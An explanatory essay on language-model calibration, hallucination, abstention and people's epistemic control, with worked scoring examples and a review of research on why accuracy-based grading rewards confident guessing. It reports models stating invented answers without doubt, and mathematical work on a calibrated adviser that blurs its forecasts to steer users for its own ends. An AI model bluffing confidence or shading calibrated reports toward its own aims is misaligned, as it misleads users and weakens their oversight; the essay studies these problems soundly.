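# AI Models That Admit Uncertainty: Calibration, Trust and Epistemic Control

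## Confidence, calibration and saying "I don't know"

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers by predicting which words are likely to come next. Much of what they write is correct, but their wrong answers tend to read exactly like right ones. Researchers call a plausible falsehood stated as fact a hallucination. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If readers could rely on a model's "probably" and "I don't know", they would have some way to tell which answers to check.

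In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three leading models "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. None of them searched the web. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's model answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; a correct expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the models replied "I don't know" or asked where the letters came from, though a reliable human assistant would have.

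The same habit appears in larger tests. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

### Internal and stated confidence

"Confidence" can mean two things, which do not always match. The first, internal confidence, is how strongly the model favours an answer. One way to measure it is to read the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next word. Many companies do not expose these probabilities (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). Outsiders then have to infer confidence from the model's behaviour, commonly by asking the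 same question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a formula. They took a model's answer, drew 20 further answers to the same question, and counted how many contradicted the first:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ further answers drawn)

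If a model gives 1961 as someone's birth year and 5 of the 20 further answers give a different year, its internal confidence in 1961 is 0.75. Differences of wording do not count, so "August 4, 1961" agrees with "1961".

The 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from the bottom of this scale. Researchers asked a leading open-source model three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers behind the PGGB test, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Each date contradicts the other two, so internal confidence is zero by the formula, although three answers give a rough estimate. Someone who asked only once would have seen a date with no sign of doubt.

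Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is, either as a number, such as "Confidence: 78%", or in words such as "probably". Numbers are easier to score, because researchers must first translate words into numbers, for instance by treating "I am not very sure" as 0.3. But numbers can look more precise than they are. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round, so "65%" usually means something like "about two in three". Wang and Zhang raise the more basic worry that stated confidence, whether in numbers or words, may reflect a style of speech the model learned in training and have little to do with its actual uncertainty. Yet stated confidence is the only kind most people see. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) stress in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that internal confidence stays hidden in the computation and users judge by the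 wording.

### Two models with the same accuracy

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence *q*, a share *q* is right:

P(answer is right | confidence = *q*) = *q*, for every value of *q*

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of 100 is 60%, 45 of 50 is 90%, and 15 of 50 is 30%.

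Only B's confidence scores help a user decide which answers to check. A user with time to check 50 answers would have to pick A's at random and would catch, on average, 20 of its 40 errors. With B, the user could check the answers marked "30%" and catch 35 of its 40 errors. B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination that A lacks. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a model like A to illustrate that calibration does not imply discrimination.

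Researchers measure the difference in two ways. The first is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

| | Right | Wrong | Squared gap, right answer | Squared gap, wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "60%" | 60 | 40 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 9.6 + 14.4 = 24.0 |
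| B, "90%" | 45 | 5 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.45 + 4.05 = 4.5 |
| B, "30%" | 15 | 35 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 7.35 + 3.15 = 10.5 |

Dividing by 100 answers gives 0.24 for A and (4.5 + 10.5) ÷ 100 = 0.15 for B.

Algebra shows why B does better and why bluffing does not help. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures miscalibration and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If B rounded its "90%" up to "100%", its average penalty on those answers would rise from 0.09 to 0.10. The second term is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so a model can lower its penalty by sorting its answers into likely and unlikely ones. A's penalty averages 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 across all its answers, while B's averages 0.09 on one half and 0.21 on the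 other.

The second measure, AUROC, captures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each model has 60 right and 40 wrong answers, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. For B, the right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and lower confidence in 15 × 5 = 75, and the remaining 750 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore (1,575 + 750 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,400, or about 0.81.

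AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B gave "99%" where it now gives "90%", and "80%" where it now gives "30%", its AUROC would stay at 0.81, but its Brier score would rise to about 0.28, worse than A's. A user who took those labels at face value would trust B's answers far too much, but anyone with a record of how often B was right at each label could correct for this by reading "80%" as "30%". Poor discrimination is harder to fix from outside, because A gives all its answers the same confidence and no relabelling can separate them.

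Most of these ideas come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", meaning shaping a forecast to suit the scoring system. His original version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern value. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, set out the definition of calibration that researchers still use. He cited evidence that experienced forecasters were on the whole well calibrated, but warned that a forecaster who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain (Model A) would pass the same test. The option of giving no answer comes instead from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow, in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On optimum recognition error and reject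 tradeoff* (1970), showed that such a machine should reject a character when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

### Abstaining, hedging and faithful uncertainty

Abstention, the language-model counterpart of Chow's reject option, means declining to answer because of uncertainty, as in "I don't know what PGGB stands for." A hedge gives an answer but marks it as uncertain, as in "It might be the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I'm not sure." There are many hedging phrases. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes "I think", "to the best of my recollection", "I could be mistaken" and "1964 is what comes to mind" among its examples. Readers differ in how much doubt they hear in such phrases.

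If Model B abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would avoid 35 errors but also withhold 15 correct answers, a loss known as the cost of abstaining. If it hedged instead, the user would get the 15 correct answers along with the 35 errors.

Researchers do not all define abstention the same way. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that does not directly answer the question, including caveats and partial answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a category of partial abstention for replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same responses.

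A hedge is informative only if it appears where the doubt is. Faithful uncertainty is a match between stated and internal confidence, answer by answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva, who gave the idea its formal definition, first score how decisive each claim sounds, as the probability that a reader would give it on the wording alone. They then compare this with internal confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

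A claim with decisiveness 0.9 and internal confidence 0.4 scores 0.5. The birthday answers score close to 0 because the model stated them flatly when its measured confidence was zero. The measure penalises needless hedges as well as missing ones. For example, "I'm really not sure, perhaps Paris" is unfaithful if the model gives Paris every time.

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence across a group of answers with how often those answers are correct, while faithfulness compares the confidence expressed in each answer with the model's own uncertainty. Model A could be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose it gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 on some questions, while its answers to others scatter. A stated confidence of 60% would then be too low for the first kind and too high for the second, even if 60% of its answers were correct overall. A model can also be faithful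 but wrong if it has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it every time without a hedge.

### What there is to be unsure about

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin toss, on which a model can do no better than 50%, however much it has read. The distinction depends on how one describes the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss, so uncertainty about the toss can also be treated as epistemic.

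Even a firm distinction between uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from chance would not cover every case a chatbot faces, because a question can itself be unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not given, so the chatbot should ask for it. More veterinary knowledge would not settle the dose, and the uncertainty is not due to chance.

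PGGB is a mixed case because the models lacked a fact and the question gave no context to show which PGGB the user meant. GPT-5 began its reply by acknowledging that the letters can mean different things, but that caveat was only about the question's ambiguity. It then gave an invented expansion without expressing any doubt.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, sort the causes of uncertainty by how a system should respond. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should abstain or look the answer up. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask for clarification. If a question has several good answers, as with "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", it should give one. Its answers to such a question will vary from one attempt to the next, and anyone who measures confidence by whether repeated answers agree may mistake this variation for doubt.

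To test whether existing methods cope with this, the researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions, one for each cause of uncertainty, and tried 16 ways of measuring confidence on five models. They scored each method by how well it picked out bad answers for rejection, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. All 16 did worse once there was a source of uncertainty besides missing knowledge. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on questions with a single answer, 0.42 when the researchers mixed ambiguous questions in with these, and 0.26 on questions with several answers. A single confidence score can indicate uncertainty without identifying its source.

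In principle, words can do better here than numbers. Yona, Geva and Matias contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". A user who gets the first reply can rephrase the question, and one who gets the second can look elsewhere. Neither reply fits a question about an unpredictable event, for which the useful reply is a probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the preprint, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable models become, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

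### Refusal, politeness and truth

Chatbots also decline to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. A model that refuses to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may have all the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from their definition of abstention, while Wen and colleagues include them. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, the system's designer scores how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response accord with human values. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a zero on any of them is enough for full abstention. That is a reasonable way to build a system, but users may get the same "I can't help with that" in every case and be unable to tell ignorance from policy. In what follows, abstention means only declining to answer because of uncertainty.

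Refusing a harmful request and saying "I don't know" may be partly the same process inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" is paired with the same question about an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie". A question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* is paired with a version that omits the year, which leaves open which film it means. Harmful instructions are paired with harmless ones. For each type of pair, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and subtracted one side's average from the other's to get a direction in the space of activations. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model abstain more, and pushing them the opposite way made it abstain less. A direction derived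 from one type also changed abstention on the other types, so the three share a component. Most of this work was on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and larger models may differ. The results suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests could also change how often it says "I don't know", but the experiment did not test this.

Politeness is another source of false signals. People hedge for social reasons, and Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that they do it more with a manager, a teacher or a parent. Someone who writes "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be quite certain that you did. Models learn from text full of polite hedges, so a "perhaps" in their output may reflect politeness rather than doubt. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), computational work on hedges has not separated performed hesitancy from genuine doubt. One practical check is whether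 a model hedges more when its internal confidence is lower. A model that adds "I could be mistaken" to every answer gives its users no more information than Model A does.

Finally, a well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Five of the answers that Model B marked "90%" were false, and with fewer errors "90%" would have been too low. Yona, Geva and Matias call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. They use "hallucination" only for errors that lack a suitable hedge, while many other authors use it for any plausible falsehood. A claim that a method reduces hallucinations can therefore mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it hedges more of them. A model can also be right every time and still be badly calibrated. One that answered all 100 questions correctly but attached "50%" to each answer would have a Brier score of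 0.25, slightly worse than that of Model A, which got 40 wrong.

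## What epistemic control means, and the argument that calibration provides it

Epistemic control is, broadly, control over what someone believes or comes to know. The phrase has no settled meaning, and writers use it for a thinker's control over their own beliefs, scientists' control over their methods, and a model's regulation of its own output. From here on, it means people's ability to decide which of a model's claims to accept and act on, and for what reasons.

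### Uses of the term

In philosophy, epistemic control means control over one's own beliefs. Some philosophers doubt that people have this control, since nobody can simply decide to believe something. Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, replies that control does not require such a choice. In one of his examples, Tia draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham also draws 99 black balls, but his confidence about the last one comes from a hammer blow to the head. They end up with the same belief, but only Tia's is under her control, because it responds to her evidence.

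A chatbot user who accepts an answer because the model has a good record on similar questions is like Tia, while one who accepts it because it is fluently written is closer to Ham, even if the answer is true. The working definition therefore includes people's reasons for accepting a claim.

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, argues that AI can make it harder for people to form and revise their beliefs, sometimes without anyone intending it. He imagines Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior. If an AI system shows her an accurate correlation between skin colour and success in her society, she may keep the belief, though the correlation doesn't show what causes success. She is still free to change her mind, but the information makes this less likely. True statements with accurate confidence levels could have the same effect.

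Other writers apply the term to the model itself. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe seven differences between human and machine judgment and conclude that language models have great linguistic skill but no epistemic control. One difference is in metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. On this account, people can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgment, but models have no such monitor, and their "I'm not sure" is just another string of words. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*, agree that models do not regulate themselves but think they could. They propose an "Epistemic Control Loop", which would detect signs of instability while a model writes and adjust the output.

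The two papers differ on whether there is anything to monitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe that useful signals exist, such as disagreement between repeated answers, and that models lack a component to interpret them. They call these signals hypotheses that nobody has fully validated. Outsiders can already measure how much repeated answers disagree, but how well this predicts errors has to be tested.

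Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make a claim that would defeat the case for calibration. They describe a condition they call "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. They say it persists even when a model's outputs are accurate or calibrated, because users receive a finished answer "without visible traces of uncertainty, conflict, or evidential grounding". But a model that stated its doubts accurately would give users a visible trace of uncertainty. The objection is stronger when users accept a figure like "90%" without asking where it came from.

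Epistemic control here means people's power over what they believe. This definition leaves open whether a model gives its users more control by reporting its uncertainty better. If the term meant a model's regulation of itself, a model that reported its uncertainty accurately would have epistemic control almost by definition, but we could conclude nothing from that about its users.

### Tracking and tracing

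The most exact definition comes from the philosophy of science. Ratti (2025), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, says that scientists have epistemic control over an instrument, method or project when two conditions hold:

- **Tracking:** the way it works responds to the standards that the scientific community accepts for the task.
- **Tracing:** at least one scientist can explain, in terms the field accepts, how it works or how it reached its result.

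Ratti illustrates both conditions with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA. Biologists meet the tracking condition by keeping each step in line with current benchmarks, and the tracing condition if one of them can explain how the final result came about. Control increases as either condition is more fully met. It makes faults easier to spot but does not guarantee success.

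Ratti adapted the conditions from work on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does wrong. A person "in the loop" may be unable to influence or understand such a system, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, required that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and that its results be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Ratti replaced moral reasons with scientific standards.

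Machine learning can fail the tracking condition while appearing to work well. In Ratti's example, a network sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information accidentally encoded in the images. It may be highly accurate, but it does not respond to anything a doctor would count as evidence.

Ratti reports that the philosopher Paul Humphreys was pessimistic about such systems, concluding that computational methods push people away from the centre of science. A neural network builds its own internal representations, spreads each feature over many nodes, and may pick out patterns for which humans have no concepts. If scientists cannot translate these representations into their own terms, they can neither track nor trace what the network does.

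Ratti's first reply is that opacity matters for only some goals. In cancer genomics, researchers cannot turn a large model into an explanation of how a cancer develops, but they can still use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its groupings with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti's second reply is that people make many of the choices that shape a system. They select the data, decide what counts as good performance, and weigh false alarms against missed cases. Ratti grants that the resulting control is only partial, because the tools also influence the scientists. Biologists who rely on opaque models may drift from explaining disease towards predicting and classifying it.

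The first reply applies well to chatbots. If a model's stated confidence had matched outcomes in the past, a user could sensibly decide whether to accept an answer without knowing how the model reached it. Calibration would then partly make up for the missing explanation. The second reply does not fit chatbots well, because the developer's staff choose the data and the performance measures. This gives control over the model to the staff rather than to the user, who may know nothing of those choices.

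### Control over beliefs and control over actions

Controlling what one believes is different from controlling what a machine does. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defines an AI system's control as the actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools, physical access and authorisations. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's bank account reports that an invoice is genuine. An employee who doubts the report keeps control over their own belief, but the doubt doesn't stop the payment if the agent can pay without approval. This difference matters less for a chatbot that only answers questions, because its answers usually have effects only when someone acts on them.

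In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight as ways of supervising AI systems. People exercise control before or during operation to prevent failures. They exercise oversight by reviewing what has already happened or by setting policy, in order to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them in future. Oversight can prevent a failure only if someone can also exercise control.

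A nurse who sees "Confidence: 30%" beside a dose and looks up the dose before giving the drug is exercising control in this sense. Oversight is when the hospital reviews last month's answers and finds that only 60% of those marked "90%" were right. The nurse depends on this review, because checking whether "30%" is accurate requires comparing many stated confidences with the outcomes. Manheim and Homewood stress that all oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and that some systems work too fast for a person to step in. Reversing a fraudulent bank payment afterwards may be good enough, but a wrong dose may be impossible to undo.

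### The argument in four premises

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that models tend to be overconfident and that this can make it harder for users to assess what they read. It is natural to infer that accurate confidence would make it easier. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model has a usable signal of its own errors.
2. The model's words can carry that signal.
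3. People read the stated uncertainty and use it well.
4. The surrounding system can act on it.

**Conclusion:** a model that states its uncertainty accurately gives people epistemic control.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact. The first premise holds if the model's internal confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. The second holds if phrases such as "I'm not sure" appear on low-confidence answers and not on others. The third holds if the pharmacist notices such a phrase and checks a reference work, without also checking every answer that lacks one. The fourth holds if a reference work is available and the pharmacist is allowed to hold back the prescription while checking.

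Calibration alone does not secure even the first premise, because the model's confidence must also discriminate, as Model B's does and Model A's does not. Whether real models and users satisfy the premises is an empirical question, but three imagined advisers can help test whether the conclusion logically follows from them.

### Three advisers

The first adviser is calibrated, so its "30%" answers are right 30% of the time, but the staff of a busy clinic approve every recommendation regardless. If they could look up the doubtful ones but don't, they have the ability to govern what they accept and fail to use it. If the software offers only an "approve" button, or the clinic allows three seconds per case, they lack that ability. Manheim and Homewood describe systems of the second kind, in which a human is present to tick a box but nobody designed the process to respect that person's judgment.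 The adviser is the same in both versions, so its accuracy cannot be what gives people control. The argument therefore needs its third and fourth premises, which are about people and institutions.

The second adviser is calibrated and people listen to it, but they cannot check it, perhaps because it forecasts events decades away or is too new to have a record. Its users trust the "90%" answers, look into the "30%" ones, and do well. But they would have treated an adviser with invented percentages the same way. Like Ham, they have good beliefs for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

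Checking an adviser's calibration takes a lot of data. Suppose an adviser gives ten answers marked "90%" and nine or more are right. An adviser that was right only 70% of the time would do as well in about 15% of such trials. With 100 answers, the two are much easier to tell apart. An adviser that is right 90% of the time gets at least 85 correct in about 96% of trials, and one that is right 70% of the time almost never does. But someone must already know the correct answers to 100 comparable questions. Few individual users do, so most have to rely on organisations that run such tests.

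Marchal and colleagues say that to be trusted, an AI system should demonstrate competence as well as admit its limits, and people should be able to audit its claims and disprove them if they are false. They want it to state, for example, what would make its conclusion fail. They add that human experts owe part of their credibility to institutions such as peer review, and that AI systems will need similar support. They expect that if a system's knowledge exceeds that of its examiners, evaluation will shift from whether its answers are correct to whether its reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

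Individual users currently have little epistemic control. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) examined prompts that people share online to try to control how models present knowledge. Models interpret these instructions inconsistently, and interfaces give users no way to verify that a model has followed an instruction, such as one to be honest about its uncertainty.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that people have good reason to believe the stated confidence. One could argue that the third premise already includes this, because nobody uses a signal well without a reason to trust it. That premise would then require much more than careful reading.

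The third adviser has an excellent record that anyone can inspect, but it has its own aims. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who gains or loses depending on what a decision-maker does. The decision-maker accepts the expert's forecasts as long as they pass a calibration test on past outcomes. The expert can pass by telling the truth, but Jain and Perchet show that other strategies also pass.

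In their weather example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster says only "60%" or "40%" over ten days, and passes the calibration test because it rains on three of the five "60%" days and two of the five "40%" days. A third, who says only "100%" or "0%", fails. Calibration thus allows a forecaster to blur the truth but not to exaggerate it. The forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones, which means they have the same average and are no more spread out.

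The blurring can serve the forecaster's interests. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%, with both equally common. Precise forecasts help its reputation, but vaguer ones keep users on the site for longer while they look for more information. For some weightings of these two benefits, the best calibrated strategy is to announce only "15%" or "85%". When the true chance is 5%, the platform says "15%" eight times out of nine and "85%" once. When the true chance is 95%, it does the reverse. The "15%" forecasts are then exactly calibrated:

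(8/9 × 5%) + (1/9 × 95%) = 15%

A user who invests whenever the forecast is above 50% will therefore invest on one in nine of the days when the platform knows the market will probably be bad. The user will see nothing wrong in their records. The Brier score does reflect the loss, at about 0.13 compared with 0.05 for truthful forecasts, but a user who sees only the 0.13 cannot know that 0.05 was possible. Jain and Perchet also cite an older result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass a calibration test, so a good record on this test does not prove expertise.

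*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) likewise studies a forecaster who chooses predictions to influence someone else's decision, and gives an example of two different forecasters who are both perfectly calibrated about the same events. These mathematical models show that the conclusion fails even for people who can check the record and act on it, though they do not show that any chatbot behaves this way. Similarly, an adviser could recommend its owner's product with accurate confidence in every claim and leave out the cheaper alternative. People have control only if the adviser's aims do not distort what it reports, or if people know enough about those aims to allow for them.

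### Deferring to AI

In the three adviser cases, people have too little control, but there is also an argument that they should sometimes give it up. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski and others have defended a view called preemptionism for human experts. On this view, users should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict. If the system is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinions will tend to make them less accurate.

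The argument is strong when the user knows only the system's overall accuracy, but it weakens once the system gives a useful confidence for each answer. Model B was right on 45 of the 50 answers it marked "90%" and on 15 of the 50 it marked "30%". Suppose a user working alone would get half the questions right in each group. That user would score 50 out of 100 alone, 60 by always deferring to the model, and 70 (45 + 25) by accepting the "90%" answers and relying on their own judgment for the rest. A preemptionist can accept this result and say that the model has no authority on questions it marks "30%", and that users can use good confidence scores to identify where its authority ends.

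Lange rejects preemptionism for AI on three grounds. First, an AI system's strong record can make it look infallible even when it has missed something its user knows. Second, human experts give signs when a question is beyond their competence, whereas AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons at all. Accurately stated uncertainty would partly answer the second objection.

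On Lange's alternative, the "total evidence" view, the output of a reliable system is a weighty reason to be considered along with the user's own. The user should still defer by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
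- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Low stated confidence would fit naturally on the list, but it could not replace the other four. A system may be biased without any sign of it in its stated confidence, and it cannot account for a symptom missing from its input.

People who defer on these terms still choose which system to trust and on which subjects, and they can withdraw their trust. But they no longer judge each claim on its merits, much as a patient may choose a doctor without being able to assess the diagnosis. Somebody has to notice when one of the four situations arises, and Lange regards this as a reason to keep humans in control that does not depend on moral or political values. He thinks few current systems qualify for such deference, though some rigorously validated medical imaging tools come close.

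The remaining control depends on specialists being able to challenge the AI system, and Lange warns that they may lose this ability if they always follow it. He hopes that his conditions will keep them in practice, because they have to keep looking for reasons to disagree. That may be optimistic if the system is very reliable, since they would rarely find any.

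## Why grading by accuracy teaches models to guess

Lange objected to deferring to AI systems partly because they show no hesitation. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offered an explanation in a September 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The four argue that learning from text makes some errors unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward a confident guess over "I don't know". If they are right, a model may have a usable signal of its own errors and still not express it, because expressing it would lower its scores.

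### Errors from next-word prediction

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if all its training text were true.

The proof compares two tasks. One is writing text. The other is an "is-it-valid" test, in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without further training, because it gives every text a probability. Its verdict counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and as "error" otherwise. Roughly, the theorem says that a base model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate on the test. In full:

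err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the is-it-valid test that the model gets wrong.
- **|V| ÷ |E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** compares the model with its training source. It is the gap between how often each produces the texts that the model rates above the threshold.

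Of the 365 possible dates for a person's birthday, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model that knows nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

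The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test, only half of which is errors. A false text above the threshold therefore has a weight of only half of 1 ÷ |E| in the test, while the model produces it with probability greater than 1 ÷ |E|. For true texts below the threshold, the argument needs a small δ, which means that the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training source does. Since few texts there are valid, nearly all of that probability falls on errors.

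A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, yet it is consistent with the theorem. Vempala discusses this case in a talk also titled *Why language models hallucinate*. Such a model puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. Pretraining tends to reduce δ. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such corrections.

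Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak form of calibration and write that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated. This is compatible with the case for calibrated answers, because δ concerns how well the model imitates text. An assistant that says "I don't know" about every birthday it never saw is a poor imitation of text in which people state birthdays, but its stated confidence can still be accurate.

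### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work them out from other text. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares predicting them to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no program could learn to do from the pictures, however advanced it was.

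For arbitrary facts like these, the theory gives a bound that depends on a simple count. A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The small terms matter only when data are scarce. With a billion training examples, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19%. With a million examples it is only about 8%.

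The singleton rate is the share of training examples that mention a person who appears in no other example. If 100 examples mention 20 people once each and 10 people eight times each, the rate is 20 ÷ 100 = 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once.

The errors can all be about people the model never read about, rather than about the singletons themselves. In the supplementary proofs by Kalai and colleagues, one such model memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the other questions. Singletons matter because, as Alan Turing realised, the share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. This model has an error rate of just under 20% in the billion-example case, so the bound could hardly be higher.

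*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result that did not cover questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the model's errors, which is consistent with the theory because greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum error rate.

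The singleton result rests on strong assumptions: the training text contains no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and the model faces questions from the same source as its training data. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The result also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another. This assumption may make the predicted error rate too high, because many facts can be partly inferred from others.

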